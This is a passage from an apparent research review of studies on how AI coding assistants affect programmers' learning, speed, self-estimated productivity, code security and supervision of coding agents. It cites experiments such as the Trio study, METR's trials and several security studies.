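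Participants had 35 minutes to write both a timer that prints a line every second while other functions run and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Everyone got a short explanation of the concepts and could search the web. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could see their code and write the complete solution on request.

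The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points. Participants had to find errors in code, work out what code does and answer questions about concepts, but did not have to write any code. They knew that a quiz would follow, but the researchers also asked them to work as fast as they could and paid everyone $150 regardless of performance.

Anthropic's summary of the study describes the participants as "mostly junior", which seems inconsistent with the paper. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, and only four had three years' experience or less. The experiment therefore resembles an experienced developer learning an unfamiliar tool more than a beginner learning to program.

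The group without AI scored 4.15 points higher on the quiz on average. That is 15% of the 27 points, so the published gap of 17 percentage points is slightly too large. A chart in Anthropic's summary also puts the group without AI at about 65%. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.738, meaning the average participant without AI did better than about 77% of the AI users. The p-value was 0.01, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But with only 26 people in each group, the estimate is rough, and the true effect size could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3.

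AI users took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.39). Every AI user finished the second exercise, but four people without AI ran out of time. We don't know how long those four would have needed, so the assistant probably saved somewhat more than two minutes.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on the questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors, and the typical AI user into one. For example, someone who writes trio.sleep(1) without "await" finds that the program doesn't pause, and Python warns that the step was never awaited. After spending a few minutes working out why, they will probably recognize the same mistake in a quiz. An AI user is more likely to get code with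 "await" already in place. The Saarland students similarly learned about the commit instruction after first leaving it out. The explanation fits the results, but Shen and Tamkin didn't test it by varying how many errors people met, and they hadn't planned in advance to compare types of question.

They also didn't give anyone a human partner, so we can't tell whether a colleague's help would have had the same downside. The retest by Gardella and colleagues is still the closest comparison, but it was too small to settle the question.

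### What the pilot studies showed

Shen and Tamkin ran four pilots first. In the first, with 39 people, 35% of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers noticed this because these participants copied the instructions and pasted in finished code. In the second, with 107 people, about 25% still used AI despite stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to a recruitment platform that let them record participants' screens, and could confirm that nobody in the group without AI used it.

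An experiment that only asks programmers not to use AI may therefore end up comparing heavy users with light ones, which would make the effect of AI look smaller than it is.

In the last pilot, with 20 people, the AI users were significantly faster (d = 1.11) but scored much worse on the quiz (d = 1.7). Only 60% of the people without AI finished both exercises, compared with 90% of those with it. The recordings showed that several people without AI had lost time on ordinary Python, such as formatting text, so the researchers added hints about these things for the main study. In that study, the speed advantage was no longer significant.

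This was a sensible change for a study of learning Trio, but it removed a chore that assistants do well and that programmers still face at work. The study's design therefore partly explains why AI saved no significant time, and the result is weak evidence about how much time assistants save elsewhere.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six groups by how they used the assistant.

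| What the participants did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code (delegation) | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then let the AI write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
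| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 33% and the twelve in the bottom three about 69%, as high as the group without AI. The people in the last row worked almost exactly like the delegators, except that they asked follow-up questions. If those questions made the difference, they raised scores by 47 percentage points and took four and a half extra minutes.

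According to Anthropic's summary, the analysis doesn't show that the pattern of use caused the quiz score. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and the groups had between two and seven members. Someone who already understands asynchronous programming can ask one question about a concept and write the rest. Someone who is lost will keep sending broken code back for repair, and the same confusion will probably make them slow and lower their quiz score. The 86% comes from two people, either of whom may simply have been good at the task.

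Experiments in which researchers decided what kind of help people got provide better evidence on this point. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews experiments on learning with AI in several subjects, including one with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. An ordinary GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48%, but students who had used it scored 17% lower on a later exam without AI than students who had never had it. A version of the tutor that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores even more, with no detectable loss on the exam. In mathematics, at least, the kind of help affects learning, and not only the kind of student who asks for it.

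The other experiments in the review disagree about the overall effect of AI access. In one with 211 participants, access raised scores on a supervised test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. In a set of trials with 1,222 participants, it lowered performance without AI by about 0.42. In both, though, participants who asked for explanations or hints did better than those who asked for finished answers. As in the Trio study, participants chose for themselves what to ask.

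### Goedecke's objections

People quickly used the Trio study to argue that AI makes programmers slow and ignorant. Two days after the study came out, the software engineer Goedecke accepted in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that people who hand a whole problem to an AI learn less, but he disputed much of the rest.

Goedecke is baffled that so many participants retyped the assistant's code by hand. Nine AI users did this, nine pasted the code, four did some of both, and four wrote their own. Goedecke reads the paper's chart as showing that the AI users were 25% faster if the people who spent most of their time retyping are left out. This is a fair objection to the finding about speed, although removing slow people from only one group will always make that group look faster. It doesn't affect the finding about learning, because people who retyped the code scored about the same on the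 quiz as people who pasted it. Retyping an answer seems to teach no more than pasting it.

Another objection is that people who learn less from each task may still learn more in total if they complete more tasks. The AI users scored about three quarters as high as the others. If quiz scores measured learning exactly, the AI users would need to do a third more exercises in the same time to learn as much. At the speed measured in the experiment, they could have done about 9% more. If they actually needed 25% less time per task, they would learn roughly as much as the others.

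But participants probably wouldn't have scored zero on the quiz before the exercise. Of the 52, 38 had already used asyncio, Python's standard library for the same kind of programming, so many could have answered some questions without touching Trio. If they would have scored 30% beforehand, the AI users gained 20 points and the others 37, so the AI users would need nearly twice as many exercises to catch up. They would also have to spend the time they saved on more exercises and learn something different from each. Goedecke doesn't claim that they do, and suspects there is no real substitute for working through code by hand.

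Goedecke adds that companies pay software engineers to deliver working code, not to learn. That is true, but it isn't evidence of how much they learn, and a company that needs someone to find errors in its code is also paying for what that person has learned. Goedecke suggests that engineers may have to spend perhaps a fifth of their time studying the code they are responsible for.

GPT-4o was already old when the study appeared, and Goedecke wonders whether AI users would have had fewer problems with a stronger model. They probably would have, but the assistant could already solve both exercises completely. A stronger model might have prevented the few errors its users did run into, and if people learn to debug by running into errors, they would have learned even less.

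*(Im)Paired Programming*, the 2026 experiment with coding agents, gives some support for this. Its 54 computer science students had 50 minutes to build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent that edited their files directly, while the others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and offered only general snippets of up to five lines. Everyone then answered 12 questions about their own program, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a certain line changed.

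Students with the agent built better games in less time than the chatbot users, but understood them much less well (d above 0.80). When they had 20 minutes to add features without the agent, they did only slightly better than the chatbot users, and that advantage seems to come from starting with better code. The experiment tested whether students understood their own program, which is narrower than learning a skill, and its agent ran on GPT-4.1, which is no longer current. Still, it shows that moving from chat to agents doesn't solve the problem.

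### What students remember two days later

The Trio quiz came minutes after the exercises, so it couldn't show whether the gap would last. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested students twice. They gave 59 computer science students at the University of New South Wales, mostly novices, half an hour for three exercises in C, and analyzed the results of 55. One group had ChatGPT with GPT-4.5, and the other had Google with its AI features switched off.

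| | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the exercises | 89% | 69% |
| Recall quiz, straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| The same quiz, 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |
| Average time on the exercises | 16.4 minutes | 24.1 minutes |
| Share of the code that students considered their own | 45% | 81% |

Both gaps in recall are statistically significant and about as large as the gap in the Trio study. The students with ChatGPT had learned less to begin with, and they didn't forget faster over the two days.

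In a quiz straight after the task, students had to write down a line of the code they had just submitted. Of those without AI, 85% could do it accurately, compared with 48% of those with ChatGPT. This result is limited, because a student who can't remember a line may still be able to work it out again. The quiz combined recall of such details with questions on general programming concepts, and the researchers didn't ask students to solve a new problem alone.

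The students without AI also spent 50% longer on the exercises, so they may have remembered more because of the extra time. Bergh and Vassar can't tell whether the time or the absence of AI explains the difference. The distinction hardly matters to a student deciding whether to use ChatGPT, since finishing sooner is a large part of the appeal.

Of the 29 students with ChatGPT, 15 pasted in the task and accepted the answer, while 14 wrote their own code and used ChatGPT to check it or find bugs. Bergh and Vassar don't compare the two groups' quiz scores, which would have been a larger test of the patterns in the Trio study. One student tried to use ChatGPT as a tutor that gave only questions and hints, but the conversation went in circles and the student never reached the third exercise. This suggests that learning with an assistant takes skill, at least with that model.

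### Practice over years

An hour-long laboratory study can show little about what happens over years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) covers a longer period, using the records of 10,419 people on Codeforces, a website where programmers solve practice puzzles and enter contests that determine their chess-style rating.

Yao couldn't see who used AI, so inferred it from how people practiced. Someone who submits an AI's answers would be expected to often be right on the first attempt, need few attempts per puzzle and seldom submit a quick fix after a failure. Among ordinary users, those whose practice fitted this pattern more closely after ChatGPT's release improved less. Fitting the pattern one standard deviation more closely was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, compared with an average gain of 300.

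There was no significant link among finalists in two elite contests that ban AI. In one of these contests, finalists who had started competing since Copilot appeared did slightly better if their practice had shifted further toward the pattern. Yao interprets this to mean that the qualifying rounds screen out people who let AI do their practice for them, and that those who remain use it to practice more effectively.

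This evidence is weak, though it points the same way as the experiments. The shift in practice habits didn't begin when Copilot or ChatGPT came out, and it was largest on fairly hard puzzles, where AI was least likely to supply a correct first answer, so something other than AI may explain it. The difference between ordinary users and finalists is barely significant and depends on which finalists kept practicing on the site. Yao sometimes writes of skill "erosion", but means skill that never formed.

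### Short experiments and whole courses

Maier and colleagues' meta-analysis is harder to reconcile with the experiments. In courses where students took the exam without AI, those who had learned with it did about as well as the others. The Trio and New South Wales experiments both found losses of more than 0.7 standard deviations, about twice the largest loss in the meta-analysis's confidence interval.

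The two results can both be right. Students in a course can make up for what they missed in an exercise they did with ChatGPT, because they also have lectures, homework and weeks to prepare for the exam. Participants in the experiments had no such chance. The experiments show that people learn less from a task when an AI does much of it, and the courses suggest that teaching can compensate. Professional work resembles the experiments more than the courses, because developers are rarely tested later on features they built with an assistant.

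The same meta-analysis also found a productivity gain of 0.33 standard deviations from AI assistance across 14 studies, which would put the average programmer with AI ahead of about 63% of those without. The gain was large in laboratory experiments (0.73), but in companies (0.19) and open-source projects (0.01) it was too small to distinguish from zero. Maier and colleagues searched for studies up to December 2025, so these figures mostly concern completion and chat tools. With those tools, the extra output that Goedecke hopes will make up for shallower learning seems to have been smaller at work than in the laboratory.

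### Losing a skill one already had

So far, all the evidence concerns people who didn't learn something, which is easy to confuse with deskilling. None of the participants in the Trio experiment had any skill with Trio to lose, but *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), an article in *Nature*, presents the experiment as a test of whether skills are being lost in computing.

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. Lenharo describes a study of doctors in Poland who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies and began to use an AI system that points out precancerous growths. In the three months before they had the system, they found at least one growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without it.

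That is a drop of about a fifth among experts, but the study compares different patients in different months, so something else may also have changed. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the system become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors may have kept their skill but been less attentive, which is closer to complacency than to deskilling and might be easier to reverse.

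Lenharo also describes a clearer case, a study of accountants who had relied on automated, non-AI accounting software for more than ten years. When the software was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Two studies cited by Yao suggest, by contrast, that people can learn from working with AI. In the first, call-center workers used an AI assistant. When it broke down, they still handled chats faster than they had before they started using it, so they had apparently learned from it. The second was a three-month experiment with patent lawyers. Senior lawyers who had worked with AI did better on a later task without it than colleagues who had not. Junior lawyers didn't improve on average, but more of their results were either good or poor.

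Perhaps experts gain from an assistant at first and lose skills only after years without practice, as the accountants did, but there is very little evidence on experienced programmers. Maier and colleagues list deskilling among the topics that still need long-term study. Such a study would have to test the same developers before and after a year or more of working with AI, and compare them with developers who had kept writing code by hand. It may be difficult to find developers who still work by hand, given how many of Shen and Tamkin's pilot participants couldn't manage without AI for an hour.

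Experienced developers can fall behind even if they forget nothing, because companies often replace their libraries and tools, and everyone starts as a beginner with a new one. In the Trio study, AI users scored lower than those who worked without AI at every level of experience, though the least experienced group had only four people. A developer who hands every new library to an assistant may end up knowing only outdated tools well.

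### How lost skill makes checking less worthwhile

People who lose a skill or never acquire it are worse at catching an assistant's errors, so under the checking rule they have less reason to check. In the example used for that rule, 95% of suggestions are right and a check takes 3 minutes. If d, the share of errors that a check catches, falls from 0.8 to 0.4, a check saves only 2.4 minutes on average, less than the 3 minutes it takes.

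These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how far d falls. The closest measure is the debugging questions in the Trio quiz, where AI users were furthest behind those who worked without AI.

The consequences are larger than the change in d suggests. If five of 100 suggestions are wrong, the skilled programmer checks all 100 and lets one error through, while the less skilled programmer has no reason to check and lets all five through. Checking stops being worthwhile for the less skilled programmer once about 94% of suggestions are right, compared with about 97% for the skilled one, so the people least able to judge an assistant's work have reason to stop checking it soonest.

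By the rule alone, that isn't over-reliance, but the rule leaves out what a programmer learns by checking. In this example, the less skilled programmer loses 0.6 minutes by checking. If the programmer goes on to check another 1,000 such suggestions, this check needs to raise d by only 0.01 percentage points to make up the lost time. A programmer who wants to improve should therefore keep checking, and stopping is over-reliance. But the benefit takes months to arrive, so someone with a deadline today is likely to skip the check.

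A more experienced colleague can make up for a low d in the meantime. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline*, reports that Adrian Harwood, head of research software engineering at the University of Manchester, never gives a junior engineer a project to do alone. Senior engineers review the juniors' pull requests, including AI-written code, and point out and explain problems that the juniors don't yet have the experience to see. This takes senior engineers' time, and it will work only as long as some people still become senior engineers.

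## How well developers judge the speed and safety they get from AI

Senior engineers can make up for a junior colleague's weak checking only if they can tell when an assistant is helping, and experience doesn't guarantee that. In an early-2025 experiment by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. Afterwards, they believed the tools had cut their time by 20% (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

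### A coin flip for each task

The developers worked on large, well-known projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat assistant and agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When it was not allowed, they could not use any generative AI. They logged their own time, including time spent on changes reviewers requested, and usually recorded their screens. The 246 tasks took two hours on average.

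The developers described each task before the coin flip, so AI could not change what counted as a task. If the researchers had counted pull requests instead, a developer could have looked more productive by splitting one change into two. The forecasts also helped correct for chance differences in difficulty between the tasks done with and without AI. Tasks with AI took 34% longer, but the developers had expected those tasks to be slightly harder anyway, and adjusting for this reduces the slowdown to 19%. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown may have been tiny.

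Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the predictions and the outcome work out like this:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 (102 to 139) |

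The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take long, but they misjudged how AI would change those times. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without.

### Why the tools slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects very well, and lost the most time on the issues they knew best. The projects were old and had over a million lines of code on average. The tools lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of the projects. They were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

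The fifth cause is over-optimism. The developers could leave the tools off, so anyone who judged the tools correctly would have used them only where they helped. The developers checked the AI's code and threw much of it away, which took time. They over-relied on the tools by continuing to ask for code, not by accepting it unchecked.

Becker and colleagues point out that the subgroups are too small to prove any one of these causes. Some developers may also have traded speed for comfort, knowingly or not, since several said that working with AI took less effort. The result describes early-2025 tools used by developers who knew their code unusually well. Becker and colleagues expected that more reliable tools could speed up even these developers.

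### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025. Six months later it announced that the data were unreliable and that it would redesign the study. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

The data covered more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first experiment. Those ten now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but the estimated effect for the returning developers had changed from a slowdown to a speedup.

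Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for pay, and some refused to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One explained, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours" when the same work would otherwise take 20. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruiting harder.

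Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks. AI makes no difference to eight of them and cuts the other two to 15 minutes each, so it cuts the total time by 15%. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the experiment, the researchers measure no speedup.

Becker and colleagues therefore think the true speedup was probably larger than they measured. But this assumes that developers know which tasks AI will speed up most, and the first experiment gives some reason to doubt that. TFD (2026), a pseudonymous blogger, checked the assumption in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI cut the time by about 6% across all tasks and by about 12% on the tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. This supports METR's reading, because it suggests the forecasts were somewhat informative, but a 12% saving is far smaller than a drop from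 20 hours to two.

A second problem is that a developer who starts a coding agent on one task and works on another while waiting can't easily say how long either took. METR is considering several other designs. It could assign each developer to work either always or never with AI, which would stop developers from holding back individual tasks but would probably make more of them refuse to take part. It could also give everyone the same fixed tasks, but that would bring back the artificial exercises that the first experiment was meant to avoid.

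### A quarter more tasks at three companies

By contrast, the largest experiments on the question found that AI increased developers' output. Cui and colleagues studied 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, some of whom got access to an AI assistant that completed code inline. Access raised the number of tasks they completed by 26%, according to *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), and less experienced developers gained the most. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarizes the same results as showing little or no gain for senior developers who knew their code well.

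METR's 16 developers were the kind of people who gained least at the three companies, so the difference in participants explains much of the apparent conflict. The kind of code may matter too. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) propose in *Vibe Coding*, a review of research on AI-assisted development, that AI saves time on new code but saves less, or even slows developers down, on mature projects. They know of no study designed to test this.

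The two sets of researchers also measured different things. Completing 26% more tasks in the same hours means spending 21% less time on each, but only if the tasks stay the same size. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, and Becker and colleagues object that developers with AI may break their work into smaller pieces. Developers may also choose more of the tasks that AI is good at, a real gain that doesn't show up when researchers fix the list of tasks in advance. Maier and colleagues' meta-analysis, which found a much smaller average gain in companies than in laboratories, suggests that 26% is on the high side for completion tools.

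Developers can also underestimate how much time an assistant saves them. In the best-known laboratory experiment, Peng and colleagues had freelancers write a simple web server in JavaScript, and Copilot cut the time taken by 55.8%. Those who used it thought it had saved them about 35%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). The task was small and standard, and Becker and colleagues suspect that Copilot's model had seen a lot of similar code in training.

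The freelancers estimated a 35% gain from AI and the open-source developers estimated 20%, a difference of 15 points. The measured effects differed by about 75 points, as the freelancers took 56% less time with AI and the open-source developers took 19% more. Two experiments with different people and tools are limited evidence, but developers' estimates seem to mostly reflect a general belief that AI helps a fair amount, and to depend only a little on what happened in their own work.

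### What surveys of time saved can tell us

If so, companies should be careful about relying on their developers' estimates of how much time AI saves. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, and the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. That means 67% less time, compared with 38% at the optimistic end of the returning developers' interval. The people and tasks differ, and METR's experiment missed the keenest users, but these differences probably don't explain the entire gap.

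Respondents gave lower figures, between 1.4 and 2 times, when METR asked how much more valuable their work had become. A difference makes sense because AI can save a lot of time on work that isn't worth much. For example, a researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand, and that nobody would have bothered to build without AI. METR also looked closely at seven people who gave answers of ten times or more. It could see the public work of two and was confident that both had overstated the value.

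*Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,989 developers at the bank BNY Mellon, of whom 86% were satisfied with Copilot, although about 60% thought it saved them less than an hour a week. Satisfaction and time saved correlated only weakly (r = 0.34), and nearly 400 developers were very satisfied with a tool that they thought saved them half an hour a week. So developers who like an assistant don't necessarily think it makes them faster, and managers who treat satisfaction scores as evidence of speed are making a mistake.

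In a 2025 survey by the software company Atlassian, 68% of developers said AI saved them ten or more hours a week. A year later only 26% said so, as InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports. The tools improved a great deal over that year, so the real savings are unlikely to have fallen by that much. Many developers may have overestimated their savings at first and lowered their estimates with experience. Or, after a year of daily AI use, they may have forgotten how long tasks took without it, so the newer answers may be too low. Different people may also have answered.

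Developers also tend to see only their own part of the work. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 companies and found that assistants and agents raised coding output, but the gains didn't fully carry through to finished software. With agents, the cause was slower code review. A developer can therefore correctly judge that a change took half the time to finish and still overestimate how much sooner customers will get it.

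### Insecure code that works

Developers can log their time, but security flaws are harder to notice because insecure code usually works as intended until someone attacks it. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) tested whether programmers notice these flaws. They gave 33 people an assistant that ran on OpenAI's Codex, while 14 others worked without one. Most of the 47 were students.

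In one of the five tasks they analyzed, participants wrote a function that adds a student's name and age to a database. The easy way is to paste the name into the text of the database command. This works for ordinary names, but someone who enters part of a command instead could make the database run it and delete every record. The safe way is to send the name separately, so the database never treats it as part of the command. Twelve of the 33 people with the assistant wrote the unsafe version, compared with one of the 14 without it.

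| Task | Secure solutions with AI | Secure solutions without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open only files in a permitted folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a student to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

On every task, participants with the assistant rated their solutions as more secure, on average, than participants without it did. One participant said of an encryption key, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now". The Saarland students who accepted Copilot's suggestions on trust had a similar attitude.

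This alarming result is still often cited, but the evidence for it is weaker than its reputation suggests. When Perry and colleagues combined the tasks and adjusted for experience and security training, the effect of the assistant narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). They also report that people with secure solutions trusted the assistant much less than people with insecure ones. For signing a message, however, only one person with the assistant had a secure solution, so the comparison for that task depends entirely on that person's low trust. Other studies from the same period found little harm. In one, 58 students with a Codex model introduced at most 10% more security bugs than those without.

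### Newer assistants, similar confidence

Two experiments published in 2026 used newer models, and neither found that AI made code less secure. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) hired 159 freelancers to write the login and link-management functions of a small website. A third worked without AI, a third with the free version of Google's Gemini and a third with the paid version. The researchers scored each program from 0 to 5 for the common flaws it avoided. The groups' scores didn't differ significantly, but the study was too small to reliably detect anything less than a medium-sized effect. More experienced programmers wrote significantly more secure code, and Gemini didn't make up for a lack of experience.

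Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) also asked developers what they believed, so *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* is the closest successor to Perry and colleagues' experiment. They had 44 professionals do two Java tasks, one with Copilot running on GPT-4o and one without AI. The easier task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The harder one used OAuth, which lets a program read someone's Gmail inbox without their password.

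Everyone finished the easier task, taking 14 minutes on average with Copilot and 26 without. On the harder one, 20 of 22 people with Copilot wrote a working program, compared with 10 of 22 without it. But no program in either condition was fully secure, although the researchers had told participants that they would check for security. For example, every program that used an encrypted connection failed to verify the server's identity.

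None of the programs written without Copilot were fully secure, so the researchers couldn't have found that Copilot made secure programs rarer. Their comparison of individual flaws is more informative. Copilot users made slightly fewer of some mistakes, but the numbers are too small to mean much. Copilot also doubled the number of working programs on the harder task. Since a program has to run before it can leak data, Copilot could put more insecure code into use even if it writes no worse than people do.

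After each task, participants said whether they thought they had solved it securely. With Copilot, 31 of the 44 answers were "agree" or "strongly agree", and 31 answers were without it too. In this study, the false confidence that Perry and colleagues found among people with an assistant was just as common among people without one.

The security gap between people with and without AI has more or less closed in these two experiments, if it was ever as wide as it seemed, but a wide gap remains between how secure developers think their code is and how secure it is. Both experiments used models that are now old, and current ones may well write much safer code by default. We would still need to ask developers how secure they think that code is, and experiments on agents often leave the developer out. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), two coding agents built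 400 web applications, half of them with explicit security instructions, and an automated pipeline scanned the results. That can show what agents write, but not whether the people who use them would notice a flaw.

Developers who use assistants may also think about security when they review code rather than when they write it. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports this shift in a study of 15 professional engineers. Developers then have to notice flaws in finished code that they might once have avoided while writing it.

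### Less effort, or less time?

People may judge speed partly by effort, which would explain why developers feel faster with AI even when they aren't. Burelli and colleagues mention an early experiment in which Copilot didn't help participants finish sooner, but 79% of them preferred it.

Some physical evidence suggests that programming with AI takes less effort. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) had 60 computer science students in Italy and Denmark write two small Java programs, 20 minutes each, one with ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) and one without. Sensors measured the students' brain waves and eye movements and, in Italy, their heart rate and skin conductance. In the first task, the brain waves of students using ChatGPT indicated a lower mental load. In the second, those using ChatGPT blinked more, which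 suggests that they were less absorbed. Each sign appeared in only one of the two tasks, so this evidence is thin.

The researchers also compared how students felt with how well they did. Students rated their workload on six scales, such as mental demand and frustration. Physical demand was the only scale on which ratings correlated with performance when students worked alone but not when they had ChatGPT. With six scales, about one experiment in four would produce at least one such result by chance. Skin conductance also correlated with performance only when students worked without AI.

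Burelli and colleagues had students rate their workload but didn't ask them to estimate how much time they saved. If AI badly distorted people's sense of how they were doing, we might expect both judgments to be off, but students may know how hard they worked and still misjudge their speed. An experiment could test this by asking people to rate their effort and estimate their time savings on the same tasks, then checking whether those who found the work easiest overestimated their time savings the most.

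### Whether feedback corrects the mistake

Developers in METR's study logged the time for about 15 tasks each, but their estimate of the time AI saved them moved only from 24% to 20%. This is understandable, because no developer does the same task twice and the difficulty of tasks varies far more than the effect of AI. The study needed 246 tasks to measure the slowdown to within about 18 points either way. With 15 tasks, the margin would be roughly four times as wide, so even a developer who studied their own log carefully couldn't have told a 20% saving from a 20% loss.

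Feedback on speed therefore has to combine many people's tasks, and the little evidence on whether such feedback works is encouraging. In METR's survey, its own staff, who knew about the slowdown, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards thinking they were better calibrated, though they may have overcorrected. A company with a few dozen developers could run its own trial, flipping a coin to decide which tasks are done with AI, if the developers were still willing to do some tasks without it.

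Developers get useful feedback on security less often. Their own tests usually check whether the code works, and insecure code passes them. A breach may never happen, or may happen years later, when the author may have left. Warning developers in advance didn't help much either. All 44 participants in Mousavi and colleagues' study knew that the researchers would check for security, but only two deliberately raised it with Copilot. One asked for a security review once the program worked, got a list of recommendations and finished the task without acting on any of them. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert and got code that accepted any server's identity as genuine, which Copilot fixed only when asked to double-check the code.

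Mousavi and colleagues then added a request for a security review to the end of 38 participants' chats. Copilot corrected outdated or unspecified encryption settings in 13 of 14 cases and added the missing check of the server's name in 42% of cases. For the OAuth task, it advised developers to store passwords and keys more safely, but it never mentioned three other flaws that every program had. Asking for a review takes seconds and is worth doing, but a developer who assumes the list of fixes is complete will be more confident in a program that is still insecure.

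## Working with coding agents: supervision and code review

The programmers in Mousavi and colleagues' study could read Copilot's code piece by piece as they worked. Someone who gives a whole task to a coding agent usually sees the code only when it is finished and has to catch any flaws then. Yet people seem to be reviewing code less thoroughly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that at a software company that used AI to double its engineers' output, the share of pull requests that received a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

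### From writing code to supervising it

Suppose a developer wants the bill-splitting function to handle tips. Two human partners would discuss rounding while one of them typed. With an agent, the developer writes a paragraph of instructions and ten minutes later has 200 changed lines to read. If the agent rounded the tip in an odd way, the developer has to spot it in those lines, and nobody has had to explain the choice.

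In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects and had them draw diagrams of how they supervise the agents. The researchers adapted a framework for supervising autopilots and industrial robots into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching the agent, fixing code by hand, and updating the files that hold the agent's standing instructions. Only fixing code by hand resembles the driver's role in human pair programming.

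The move away from writing code began before agents were common. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed 158 professional engineers in October 2024 and 101 in April 2025, including 95 who answered both times. In the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code when they used an AI assistant. The engineers also reported spending less time on testing. Of six tasks, reviewing was the only one that took more time on average by their reports, and the increase was tiny (3.15 on a scale where 3 means no change).

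Vella and Blincoe propose a new category for the work that replaced writing code, "supervisory engineering work", which consists of directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. Engineers may not think of glancing over a suggestion as "reviewing code", so the survey's six tasks could have missed it. This category is a reasonable interpretation of what engineers wrote in their own words, but nobody measured their hours, and METR's developers showed that people can badly misjudge time. The survey also left out people who had tried AI tools and given them up.

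The answers show that supervising can be unpleasant even for people who feel productive. In both surveys, 84% said AI had improved their productivity. But among those who answered both, the share who said it had worsened their concentration, mental effort or speed of feedback rose from 14% to 27%.

In *From Assistants to Agents*, Appelt and Glauben (2026) gave 24 developers tasks in unfamiliar code, with Copilot as either a chat assistant or an agent. The agent cut average time by 61.7% and self-reported workload by 57.4%. The developers' code was not significantly more correct, and they moved from working with the assistant to passively supervising it.

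### A quarter more pull requests at Microsoft

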